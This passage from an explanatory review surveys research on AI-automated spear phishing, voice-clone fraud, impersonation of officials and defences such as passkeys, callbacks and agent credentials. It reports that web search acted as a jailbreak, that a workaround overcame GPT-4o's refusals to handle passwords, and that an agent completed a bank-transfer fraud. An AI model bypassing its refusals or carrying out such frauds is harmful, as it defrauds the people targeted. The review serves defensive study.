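Kim and colleagues conclude that web tools can act as a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. They did not test why. One possible explanation is that developers had mostly trained refusals on plain conversations, so a request that led to a search looked like an ordinary research task. The numbers are also small. The researchers used only their own addresses when they compared refusals with and without search for the emails about login details and money, so a difference of one refusal could be chance. Claude's seven refused posts and six refused celebrities are less likely to be due to chance.

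The safeguards seem to have protected celebrities more than professors, and private email accounts somewhat more than work accounts. Claude and Gemini sometimes refused to promote Dogecoin in a celebrity's name but never in a professor's, although a celebrity has more means of exposing a fake. Without search, Claude would write a general email to an institutional address but not to a Gmail address, even though an agent can find work accounts most easily.

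The researchers proposed that AI companies make their models obey robots.txt files, which list the pages a website's owner wants automated programs to avoid. This would help where the AI company runs the search tool. In the KAIST experiments, the researchers' own program opened the pages, so the companies could not have enforced such a rule.

### Models that have since been replaced

The researchers last confirmed on September 1, 2024 that their methods worked, and all three models are now out of date. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025 and recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead, according to its developer page *Model deprecations*. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* lists September 2025 as the retirement date for the last stable version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Programmers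 can still use it, but OpenAI plans to end their access in January 2027.

Nobody outside the team can repeat the experiments exactly, because two of the models are no longer available and the researchers withheld their prompts. The published code for *When LLMs Go Online* contains placeholders, and other researchers have to ask the team for the missing parts. Withholding the prompts was a sensible precaution, but readers have to rely on the team's own description of how hard it tried to get the models to perform the tasks.

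Later models are better at searching and reading pages, so the lookup results probably understate what an agent can find today. Developers have also changed both the models and their safeguards, so the refusal results may no longer hold.

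## 2024 to 2026: trials of emails written from a looked-up profile

Participants in the KAIST survey only said what they would do with a deceptive email. Two other teams sent such emails to real inboxes and counted the clicks, which is a better test of whether looked-up facts make a false message work. In one trial, 54 percent of the people who received an automatically written email clicked its link, compared with 10 percent in the other.

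### Four kinds of email for 101 people

For *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists on and around university campuses. They first released the results in 2024 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, and a journal published a later version in February 2026. Participants stated their affiliation and field of work, and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". The researchers told them only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing and that they had recorded clicks.

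The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. A control group received real spam, lightly rewritten, advertising a research workshop. Another group received an email that the researchers wrote themselves, following published advice on persuasion. It seemed to come from a respected academic at a top university and offered a place on a research project, with only the recipient's name changed.

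For the remaining two groups, an agent built on GPT-4o searched the web for each person, usually read two to five sources and compiled a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on the profile. One group received the emails unedited. For the other, two researchers checked each profile and email and could correct them.

The spam drew clicks from 12 percent of its recipients, the researchers' own emails from 54 percent, the fully automated emails from 54 percent and the corrected ones from 56 percent. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind a 54 percent result could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 35 to 71 percent. The results show that the automated emails drew more clicks than the spam, but not that the software was as good as an expert. In 11 of the researchers' 24 emails, a formatting mistake turned much of the text into one large link. Eight of those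 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13, a difference that may be due to chance.

Even so, the models seem to have improved. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier trial with 112 people, GPT-4's emails, which did not use individual profiles, drew clicks from 30 to 44 percent of recipients, while emails people designed drew 69 to 79 percent.

Heiding and colleagues judged 88 percent of the agent's profiles correct and sufficient. Another 8 percent described the right person but contained little of use, and 4 percent described somebody else. Participants had supplied their affiliation and field, which helped the agent pick out the right person even when the name was common. Research and writing together cost about four cents per email. When two of the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, it took an average of 34 minutes per person.

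About 40 percent of the people who received a profile-based email and explained their reaction said the personal details made them trust it. But the expert email did just as well without looked-up facts, so this trial does not show that lookup was necessary. One well-chosen offer suited a group of students and researchers. The team expected it to fail with a more varied audience but did not test this.

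### A trial across a whole university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) covered a more varied group, the 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The trial was part of the university's regular phishing training, which employees could not opt out of. A week before the first emails, every employee received a briefing with a link to training material and instructions to delete anything suspicious.

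Given only an employee's email address, the software searched the web for it and kept up to five pages. It found public information about 4,010 of the employees. Language models then extracted the relevant facts, wrote a profile, chose the most suitable of 12 invented senders and composed an email, typically an invitation to a conference or a research collaboration. These were small open-weight models running on the researchers' own hardware, so no AI company could have noticed or refused the requests. The software was simpler than an agent because it followed the same steps for everyone and no model decided what to search for next.

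For comparison, a senior phishing researcher wrote personalized emails to 100 randomly chosen employees, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Other employees received one of two generic emails, either a password notice modelled on the university's earlier training exercises or a staff survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Published click rate |
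|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalized by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalized by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The two generic emails together had a click rate of 3.9 percent. The published 10.0 percent is a share of the 3,310 emails sent, while the other rates are shares of the emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, it would be 10.4 percent.

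The specialist and the models had the same information and invented senders, so the gap between 10 and 24 percent reflects how well each used the information. Czybik and colleagues consider their result the minimum an attacker could achieve. In a small side test, ChatGPT produced better profiles than their local models, and commercial models have improved since.

The models were far cheaper than the specialist. Producing 4,010 emails took about 50 hours on one graphics processor of the kind usually rented, and cost an estimated $120, or $0.03 per email. At a 10 percent click rate, that is about $0.30 per click. The specialist spent seven minutes on each email, or almost half an hour of skilled labour per click.

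### How much the looked-up facts added

The paper's best-known figure is that personalization multiplied the click rate by 2.74. Czybik and colleagues reached it by dividing the rate for all personalized emails by the rate for all generic ones:

(354 ÷ 3,276) ÷ (144 ÷ 3,653) = 10.8% ÷ 3.9% = 2.74

The 354 clicks include 24 from the specialist's emails. Without those emails, the ratio is about 2.6. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, gives a ratio of 2.4, which is consistent with a comparison with the password notice alone (10.0 against 4.1 percent).

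A larger problem with all three ratios is that the two groups of recipients may differ in more than the type of email they received. Every personalized email went to someone with public information, while most of the generic emails went to employees the search had found nothing about. Those employees might use their work email less, for example, and more of the emails to them failed to arrive.

The trial allows a fairer comparison because the researchers randomly chose 600 people with public information to receive generic emails instead of personalized ones. The table below adds up the published counts for the two generic emails and groups recipients by the length of the profile the models wrote about them.

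| Public information | Clicked, personalized by models | Clicked, generic |
|---|---|---|
| Short profile | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium profile | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long profile | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| All with a profile | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) |
| Nothing found | none sent | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) |

Among people with public information, the automatically personalized emails therefore drew about 1.8 times as many clicks as the generic ones. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.5, because the generic emails to this group drew only 32 clicks. The emails also differed in subject, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the looked-up facts. An invitation to a conference may be more attractive than a request to change a password. A cleaner test would send the same invitation with and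 without the personal details.

### Why more information did not mean more clicks

People with short and medium profiles clicked about twice as often as people with long ones, which suggests that extra facts don't always make an email more convincing. Personalization hardly helped with long profiles, where 6.3 percent of people clicked on the personalized emails and 5.5 percent on the generic ones.

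Czybik and colleagues attribute this to how their models used the facts in a profile. When given only a few, the models repeated them closely and kept the email on a subject that concerned the recipient, but when given many, they paraphrased more and drifted away from the profile. The measured differences fit this explanation, but some are tiny. The typical email reused 17 percent of the words in a long profile and 18 percent of those in a shorter one, a difference that seems too small to halve the number of clicks.

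People with longer profiles may also have differed in other ways. Senior academics tend to have long profiles and may already receive many unwanted conference invitations, so they could have recognized that kind of email in particular. People with longer profiles were not more careful in general, because they clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else. The trial cannot show which explanation is right because the researchers did not vary the amount of information at random. It also measured the amount of information only by the length of the profile the model wrote, and a longer profile might have contained padding.

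A small online presence offered little protection. The Members of Parliament in Hazell's study had well-documented lives, but in Braunschweig a few facts on a staff page were enough to personalize an email. Only the 48 percent of employees whose address turned up nothing in the search escaped personalized emails.

For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 180 working adults in the United States about their jobs and had GPT-4o write eight phishing emails to each of them. The emails used four levels of information, from the name of the workplace alone to details of a coworker and a shared project. Participants knew that the emails were fake and said how they would respond. The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9 percent at the lowest level to 43.0 percent at the highest.

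Participants mentioned personal details in 61 percent of their explanations of why an email was convincing, but also in 31 percent of their explanations of why one was not. Some details were wrong. One person objected to a request for lesson plans with "I don't do lesson plans". Others distrusted an email because a colleague would have made that kind of request by chat or phone. The model had correct facts to start from because these participants supplied them, whereas an agent that looks people up will sometimes start with facts about the wrong person.

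In *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan, Maroni (2026) also found that personalized emails lost credibility if they used the wrong name. Her software started from an email address, guessed the owner's name and looked for social media profiles. The resulting emails drew more clicks than a generic one, and a relevant topic made the most difference to engagement. The students who received personalized emails had signed up through a form, while the university's IT department supplied the addresses for the generic email, so some of the difference in clicks may be due to differences between the groups.

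### Why one trial found 54 percent and the other 10

Much of the gap between the two trials must come from the recipients and the setting, because recipients in the smaller, 101-person trial clicked two to three times as often even when no model had personalized the email. Emails written by people drew clicks from 54 percent of recipients in that trial and 24 percent in Braunschweig. Generic emails drew clicks from 12 percent and 4 percent.

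The 101 participants were volunteers who had described their field of work and were expecting emails based on it. Many were students or researchers, and some who clicked said they were looking for a job or applying to similar programmes. The Braunschweig employees had not volunteered, and they had just read a warning about phishing. Some employees may have been on holiday, and some addresses may have belonged to abandoned accounts, which count as people who did not click.

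In the smaller trial, automated emails did as well as the expert-written one, but in Braunschweig they drew fewer than half as many clicks as the specialist's. Heiding and colleagues used two of the best commercial models of 2024 and knew each person's affiliation and field, while the Braunschweig software used small local models and had only an address. The Braunschweig specialist also tailored every email, whereas the experts in the smaller trial wrote one text for everybody.

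The ratios also depend on the baseline email. In the smaller trial, automated emails received more than four times as many clicks as the generic email, which was recycled spam. In Braunschweig, the password notice resembled earlier training exercises, so some employees had practised spotting it.

Both figures probably differ from what a real attack would achieve. The 10 percent from Czybik and colleagues is probably low for an ordinary workplace, because criminals give no warning, and the paper cites a field experiment in which unwarned people clicked more often. The 54 percent is probably high, because few people expect a stranger to email them about their interests.

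Both trials also used senders whom the recipients did not know, and the sender was the most common reason for suspicion in the smaller one. The trials therefore provide little evidence about emails that seem to come from a friend or a manager. The evidence on those is older. *An LLM Agent-Based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (Miyamoto, Iimura and Michishita, 2026) describes a 2007 study in which phishing emails that impersonated a friend succeeded more than four times as often as ordinary ones. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, respondents intended to open the link in 47 percent of responses to emails that mentioned a real coworker, against 31 percent for emails from a department. But the emails that mentioned a coworker also contained the most other details, and none of them claimed to come from the coworker.

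### From a click to a loss

A click in these trials led to an explanation or a questionnaire, so nobody lost anything. In a real attack, the recipient would usually also have to enter a password, make a payment or take a similar step, and some people click out of curiosity and go no further.

Heiding and colleagues found no reliable figure for how many clicks end in a loss, so they used marketing data, in which 0.6 to 7.9 percent of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. At those rates, if 1,000 people received one of the automated emails and 54 percent clicked, 3 to 43 would become victims. Assuming $136 from each victim, the researchers calculated that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Automation remains the most profitable method at every rate in that range, but the profit estimates depend on sales rates from legitimate shops.

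For a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Brachten (2025) ran a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm and counted completed actions as well as clicks. Emails personalized by a model did better on both measures than generic emails from earlier campaigns. But emails tailored to the organization led to more completed actions than emails tailored to the individual. Brachten suggests that very personal emails may make recipients suspicious, in which case a high click rate would overstate the danger.

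Click counts can also understate the danger. A single stolen account may be enough to let an intruder into a university's network, so an attacker does not need 330 people to click. Click counts also miss frauds that need no link, such as when a school accountant transfers money after receiving a payment request in the head teacher's name.

Another useful measure is how many recipients report the email to the security team, since one report can protect everyone else. In Francia and colleagues' survey, participants who would not open the link became less likely to report an email as it became more personal. The share who would report it fell from 37 to 28 percent, while the share who would only delete it rose from 14 to 20 percent. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that led to the advice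 that organizations should track leaked passwords and reports as well as clicks.

### Filters, training and damage control

The Braunschweig team exempted its emails from spam filtering during the trial, but also checked them against the university's commercial filter, which would have flagged only 1 of 3,949.

Language models may be better at detecting phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious 363 phishing emails were, and it flagged 97 percent of them, including every personalized one. GPT-4o flagged only 15 percent of the automated emails from the trial, so the choice of model matters greatly. Claude flagged none of the legitimate emails, but the test included only 18. A filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would be too disruptive for a busy office, yet it would have about a 15 percent chance of flagging none of the 18.

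Many organizations rely on awareness training, which teaches employees to recognize deceptive messages and often tests them with simulated ones. Czybik and colleagues cite three studies that found it effective and three that found little benefit. At Braunschweig, click rates were 5.3 and 7.0 percent in two 2024 exercises and 4.1 percent for the similar password notice in the new trial. The researchers think employees may have learned to spot such templates, although holidays and unused accounts could also explain the drop. One in ten recipients still clicked on the personalized emails within weeks of the briefing.

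The researchers therefore recommend adding personalized examples to the training, so that employees learn that a message can mention their real work and still be fake. This is sensible, because people who look for clumsy, impersonal writing will miss such emails. But neither trial measured whether this training reduces clicks.

Since some people will always click, Czybik and colleagues consider technical limits on the damage more dependable. Organizations can require a second proof of identity at login, so a stolen password is not enough, and give each account access only to what its owner needs. They can also remove unnecessary personal details from their websites, although a university has to publish some names and roles. The results for short profiles suggest trimming a long page to a few facts would not help much.

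### Profiling likely targets first

A defender can run the same lookup as an attacker. Heiding and colleagues propose showing people their own profiles so they can remove details that help attackers and that they have little use for themselves. People could also learn from the profile which kinds of message are most likely to deceive them, and a spam filter could use it to adapt to each user.

Miyamoto and colleagues, at the National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies in Tokyo, have turned this idea into a design for protecting senior academics from "whaling", which is spear phishing aimed at people with authority, such as those who can approve spending. Before any attack, one agent collects public information about the academic, including grants, collaborators and committee posts. Another works out whom an attacker might impersonate to deceive the academic and when, for example a research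 funding office at the end of the financial year. A further agent combines these scenarios with internal information, such as who normally approves a payment, into a defence profile.

When an email arrives, an agent compares it with the defence profile to check whether the request fits the academic's responsibilities and the usual approval route. The agent then gives a risk rating, an explanation and advice, such as confirming the request by another channel, but does not block the email. This approach suits personalized attacks because it does not need thousands of similar examples to learn from, and because it helps the recipient judge whether this sender would really make the request.

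There is little evidence so far of how well the system works. The researchers tried it on two academics, one of whom co-wrote the paper, using a few sample emails. It rated fake messages about research funds as suspicious, and a message with a newspaper article attached as low to moderate risk. They did not measure how many attacks it would miss or how many real emails it would wrongly flag.

The design also introduces new risks. An attacker could include text in an email to manipulate the agent reading it, a problem that Miyamoto and colleagues acknowledge. The defence profile could also be stolen. It lists the target's contacts, busiest weeks and approval routes, some of which no web search would reveal, so a thief would have better material for an impersonation than the attackers had in either trial.

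## 2024 to 2026: cloned voices, phone calls and access to accounts

The email trials ended when the recipient clicked, but a criminal who wants money usually also needs access to an account. A caller can get that access by answering the owner's doubts, asking for a password and using it during the call. Since 2024, researchers have tested agents that make such calls. They have also measured how well people recognize cloned voices, which are artificial copies of real people's voices.

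### How personal facts open an account

Many banks and phone companies check callers' identities by asking for a date of birth, an address or the amount of a recent payment. These questions work only if nobody else knows the answers. Birthday messages on social media may reveal a school accountant's date of birth, and a public register may list her address. The amount of a recent payment is harder to discover, unless somebody has already got into her email.

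Password resets let one break-in lead to others. When a customer forgets a password, a service typically emails a link or texts a code, so whoever controls the customer's email account or phone number can reset their other passwords. Reused passwords have a similar effect, since a password leaked from a shopping site may also open the same person's email.

The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) warns that people who post a pet's name, their schools or their date of birth may be giving criminals the answers to security questions. The FBI received more than 5,100 complaints about account takeovers between January and November 2025, with losses above $262 million, or about $51,000 per complaint. These figures cover frauds with and without AI.

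Criminals often ask the account's owner for access. A caller claims to work for the bank, reports a suspicious payment, and asks for the login details and the one-time code, then resets the password and locks the owner out. Looking up the customer's address and branch beforehand can make the caller more convincing.

Researchers have mostly studied calls to the person who holds the information. In the experiments below, no agent called a bank posing as a customer, so the results do not measure how often an agent could correctly answer the bank's questions using facts it had looked up.

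### Agents that make the calls

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) gave the voice version of GPT-4o browser tools and instructions for five common phone frauds. In the bank fraud, the agent introduced itself as a bank employee and asked for a username and password. It entered them on Bank of America's real website, asked for the one-time code and transferred money. The researchers played the victim themselves and counted an attempt as successful only if the login worked or the money moved. GPT-4o sometimes refused to handle login details, but a standard workaround overcame the refusals.

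The team ran each fraud five times, and the agent succeeded in 9 of the 25 attempts, or 36 percent. It got into a Gmail account three times out of five but completed the bank transfer only once, in a call of about three minutes that took 26 browser actions. Many attempts failed because the agent misheard a username or password. The successful transfer cost $2.51, and successes in the other frauds averaged less than 30 cents each. These figures exclude failed attempts, and if each failed transfer cost as much as the successful one, the total cost per completed transfer would be about $12.50.

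The victim in these calls was deliberately gullible. In the published example, he says "What?" once and then reads out his password. The experiment therefore shows that an agent could carry out the practical steps of a fraud while holding a conversation, but not that it could persuade anyone.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI system could persuade people to reveal information over the phone. ("Vishing" is phishing by voice.) The system converted the participant's speech to text, had GPT-4 Turbo write a reply and read the reply aloud in a ready-made artificial voice. The 240 participants played a secretary at an invented company, using a sheet of invented information about it. Each received three calls, two from callers who wanted public information and one from a caller who impersonated a colleague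 or business partner. The impersonator tried to obtain the chief executive's direct phone number, or the secretary's password or social security number. Participants did not know that the callers were automated.

In all, 124 participants (52 percent) gave away the sensitive item. The researchers varied how strongly they warned people beforehand. The counts below are derived from their published breakdown of the failed calls.

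| Instructions to participants | Phone number | Social security number | Password | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of such information | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| A stronger warning that the company has suffered such attacks | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33%) |

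The general warning did little to stop participants from disclosing the phone number. Disclosures fell from 17 to 8 only when the instructions listed direct phone numbers as an example of sensitive information, which suggests that many participants had not thought of a colleague's number as sensitive. The groups are small, but the overall decline from 77 to 33 percent is too large to be due to chance.

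A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how much warning participants had received. The success rate could be much lower in real attacks, since participants risked nothing by revealing an invented password and may have thought that helping callers was their job. But the agent knew almost nothing about them except their names. An attacker who first looked up a real secretary's manager and current projects could give the agent a more believable story.

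Some of the people who ran the 101-person email trial also worked on *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 4,100 American adults on phone scams. Participants judged recordings or transcripts of calls made with six AI voice systems or with human speakers. Overall, 16.5 percent said they would or might do what the caller asked. The figure was 36 percent for a call supposedly from a sister in distress, which used a cloned voice.

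This does not mean that a third of people would pay, because the count includes those who were unsure, and participants were judging a recording, with no caller pressing them for an answer. The voice was also not their own sister's, so the survey could not measure how much a familiar voice adds. The story seems to matter a lot, since a donation appeal read by a human reached about 33 percent. How persuasive the caller seemed was the best predictor of compliance, whether or not participants thought they were hearing a machine.

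Heiding and colleagues also estimated whether such calls would be profitable. At American wages, a human caller would lose about $27 an hour, while three of the six AI systems would earn $1 to $3. Developing a calling system would cost about $16,000, so it would have to call around the clock for 226 to 655 days to recover the investment. That makes it a poor business for someone starting from nothing, but the estimates would be different for criminals who buy a finished system or already pay callers far less than American wages.

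Ready-made systems for automated scam calls appear to be on sale. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* describes research by the security company Group-IB on a criminal kit that targets bank customers in Mexico. The kit's control panel shows active calls and success rates. Group-IB expects the method to spread worldwide, though both companies sell protection against such attacks.

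Agents may also be good at building trust over time. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a study in which people conversed for a week with a language model agent and with a human operator, without being told which was which. At the end, 46 percent complied when the agent asked them to do a task, compared with 18 percent when the human asked. The study concerned romance scams, in which the criminal invents a person, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent could keep impersonating someone the victim already knows.

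### Recognizing a cloned voice

Researchers have measured how often listeners fail to notice that a voice is artificial, and how often they mistake it for a particular person's. An impersonator needs listeners to make the second mistake.

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial service. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, listeners answered yes about 80 percent of the time. Listeners rarely confused two different people with similar voices, so they were not just answering yes every time. Another 300 listeners judged single clips as real or artificial, and correctly identified 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices, where guessing would give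 50 percent.

Tang and Groh (2026) got a lower figure in *VIPBench*, which tested 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 59 percent of the time. They judged two different real recordings of one person to be the same person only 69 percent of the time, 10 percentage points more often than with a clone. The recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, whereas Barrington and colleagues had asked each speaker to answer a series of prompts for the same project. People's voices vary with the occasion and the microphone, and listeners who expect some variation may excuse a clone's flaws.

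Most of these listeners did not recognize the speaker, even when the speaker was a public figure. A daughter should do better with her mother's voice, but familiarity may help less than people hope. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants correctly recognized the cloned voice of a professor they knew only 37 percent of the time.

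Listeners have also become more suspicious of real speech. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people tried to tell real recordings from clips made by 138 voice systems. Players spotted 71.2 percent of the fakes, close to the 72.9 percent in a similar game in 2021, but accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. The new game used different real recordings, which may explain part of the drop. The steady result for fakes is also somewhat misleading, because the new game included many older systems. Players caught only 61.3 percent of clips from commercial services, which are the easiest for a criminal to use.

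These error rates would make listening useless as a routine check. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 calls, 10 of them in fake voices. Employees as accurate as the players would catch 7 of the fakes and wrongly suspect about 355 real customers. The researchers' detection software was right 94.5 percent of the time. If it made errors equally often on real and fake voices, it would still wrongly flag about 54 real customers. Müller and Choong write that such software often does worse on voice systems it was not trained on.

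Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 short openings of scam calls to 22 people, who correctly judged whether the voice was human or AI only 37.5 percent of the time. The score was below chance, probably because of the particular clips. The human speakers were reading a script with the "ums" written in, and most listeners took five of the eight human recordings for AI. The AI voices were stock voices, so the experiment did not test cloning.

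### Impersonations of Biden, Rubio and Wiles

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a recorded call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. According to Barrington and colleagues, political consultant Steven Kramer was behind the calls, and Paul Carpenter, a magician, used a commercial cloning service to make the audio for $150. Regulators fined Kramer $6 million and the phone company that carried the calls $1 million. The operation did not need an agent, because AI supplied only the voice, people chose the message and the targets, and every voter heard the same recording.

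In mid-June 2025, someone impersonating US Secretary of State Marco Rubio opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov". The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable that CBS News described in *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and sent another a text inviting them to talk on Signal. The department believed the impostor had used AI to generate both the text and the voice, probably to gain access to information or accounts.

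An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*). The cable did not identify who was behind them, and the attempts, as described in published details, could have been made without an AI agent. A voicemail involves no live conversation, so one person could have prepared each message by hand with a voice-cloning service.

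A few weeks earlier, politicians and executives had received calls and texts from someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The Wall Street Journal reported that the impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts in her personal phone. Some recipients heard a voice like hers, which was suspected but not confirmed to be AI-generated. The contact list may have mattered more than the voice, because it contained private numbers that a web search probably would not have revealed.

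In May 2025, the FBI described a wider campaign of the same kind. The sender builds rapport, persuades the target to follow a link to another messaging app, takes over the target's account and uses its contacts to approach more people. A December 2025 update traced such impersonations back to 2023 and added officials' relatives to the list of targets, according to the National Law Review's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025).

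A fake voice can also harm the person it imitates without tricking anyone into giving up an account. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes an AI-generated recording in which a high school principal in Maryland seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He was put on leave, and police guarded his family's home after threats against them.

### Replacing knowledge questions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the rules that federal agencies follow when they check identities online. The current edition, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), bans the use of knowledge questions to verify identity. Temoshok had told PYMNTS, a payments news site, that data breaches had made the answers "pretty much publicly available".

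The methods NIST accepts test whether applicants control something or match a record. Applicants can return a code sent to a confirmed address or phone number, log in to an existing account such as an online bank account, or report the amount of a tiny test payment. Staff or software can also compare an applicant's face with the photo on an official document. An agent that found every published fact about the school accountant could still fail these checks because it would not have her phone or her face.

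The rules bind only federal agencies, so a private bank can keep asking for a date of birth. The rules also allow voiceprints as one kind of biometric comparison, although Tang and Groh expect that typical voice-recognition software at a bank would accept clones, including some that human listeners would reject. A criminal may also obtain codes sent to a phone by persuading the phone company to move the number to a different device, so NIST recommends checking for a recent transfer.

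Stronger checks can exclude legitimate users. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) reports interviews with blind and low-vision people about identity checks for government services. One participant said camera checks were inaccessible to them, which left voice checks, perhaps the method most vulnerable to AI. Face comparison also requires people to hand over an image and a document, both of which could leak. NIST's rules provide for trained staff, called trusted referees, to help applicants the normal process does not suit, but this makes the process slower and more expensive.

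### Passkeys

A one-time code does not protect an account if its owner reads it to a caller, as the victim did in the bank fraud that Fang and colleagues tested. With a passkey, the user has no code to read out. The user's device creates a pair of linked digital keys for each website and gives the site only the public one. To log in, the site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the private key after the owner unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The site checks the signature with the public key.

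The owner of a passkey never sees its private key, so they cannot read it out over the phone. The browser also offers the passkey only to the website it belongs to, so a copy of the bank's login page at another address cannot use it. Passwords leaked from other sites do not help an attacker either. Passkeys take away little privacy, because each site receives a different key and the fingerprint stays on the device.

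The weak point of passkeys is account recovery after somebody loses their device. If a bank restores access to anyone who knows the customer's date of birth, an impersonator can get around the passkey by claiming to have lost their phone. Stricter recovery checks keep out more impostors but also more real customers, especially those who share a phone or have no second device. Many people back up their passkeys through an Apple or Google account, which makes recovery easier but also makes that account more valuable to a thief.

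A passkey also doesn't stop people from authorizing something harmful after they log in. In the first half of 2025, criminals phoned employees at dozens of organizations and persuaded them to hand over login details and connect a malicious version of a business application to their company's data, according to the North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026). A passkey would have protected the login details, but an employee could still have connected the application after logging in properly. Companies can prevent this by letting only administrators approve new applications.

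### Calling back and family code words

The FBI advises people who get an unexpected call from a bank to hang up, look up the right number themselves and call it. This works against even a perfect clone, because the impostor doesn't control the bank's own line. In the study by Figueiredo and colleagues, 48 of the 116 participants who did not reveal the information did something similar without prompting. They put the caller off, for example by suggesting an email to the company's general address, and the agent hung up.

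Calling back requires no new technology or personal data, but it takes time and depends on where the number comes from. A number in the suspicious message leads back to the impostor, and the FBI warns that criminals buy search advertisements that imitate banks. Calling back also fails if the criminal has taken over the real person's phone or account. The organization has to accept the delay, because the school accountant is unlikely to check an urgent payment request if the head teacher gets annoyed whenever she calls back.

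The FBI recommends that families agree on a secret word. One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* had done so after criminals used AI voices to target older people she knew with fake family emergencies. A secret word is the answer to a knowledge question that no public record can answer. It works only while it stays secret, and a frightened parent may forget to ask for it or may say it before the caller does.

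### Proving that a user is human, and whom an agent acts for

A proof-of-personhood credential is a digital token that an issuer gives to each person once, after checking an identity document, meeting them or scanning a body part such as the iris. The holder can later prove to a website that they have one. With suitable cryptography, they can do this without revealing their name or allowing two sites to link them as the same person.

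This could stop one operator from running thousands of accounts that pose as different people. It would do much less against a single targeted impersonation. The person behind the false Rubio account could have held a valid credential, because the credential would have shown only that a human opened the account. People can also lend or sell their credentials, much as the TaskRabbit worker solved a CAPTCHA for GPT-4. The system excludes anyone the issuer cannot or will not enrol, and a careless design could let issuers and websites combine their records to trace what people do online.

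Even when an agent works for an honest user, a service may need to know that it is dealing with an agent and who sent it. An agent credential is a signed statement that identifies the agent, the person or company it acts for, and what it may do. The accountant could authorize an agent to read the school's invoices but not to pay them. The bank would check the signature and refuse a payment even if someone had tricked the agent into requesting one.

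A criminal's agent would not present such a credential, and on the phone it could claim to be human. The credential therefore protects a service only if the service can recognize agents that lack one and refuses or restricts them. Blocking or restricting these agents could shut out people who depend on software to use a website, including some with disabilities. Each use of a credential may also create a record of what a person asked an agent to do. A credential that states only the permission needed for the task would reveal less, but the bank would still have to know whose account the agent was trying to use.

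## 2025 to early 2026: agents identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts

Deanonymization means working out the name behind an account from facts about its owner, whereas an impersonator usually starts with the name. In 2023, Staab and colleagues had models infer the city or occupation of Reddit users, but did not try to name anyone. By early 2026, agents could name users too. In one test, an agent correctly named two thirds of a group of users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, but all of them had openly linked their accounts to their real names.

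### Four agents that compile a profile

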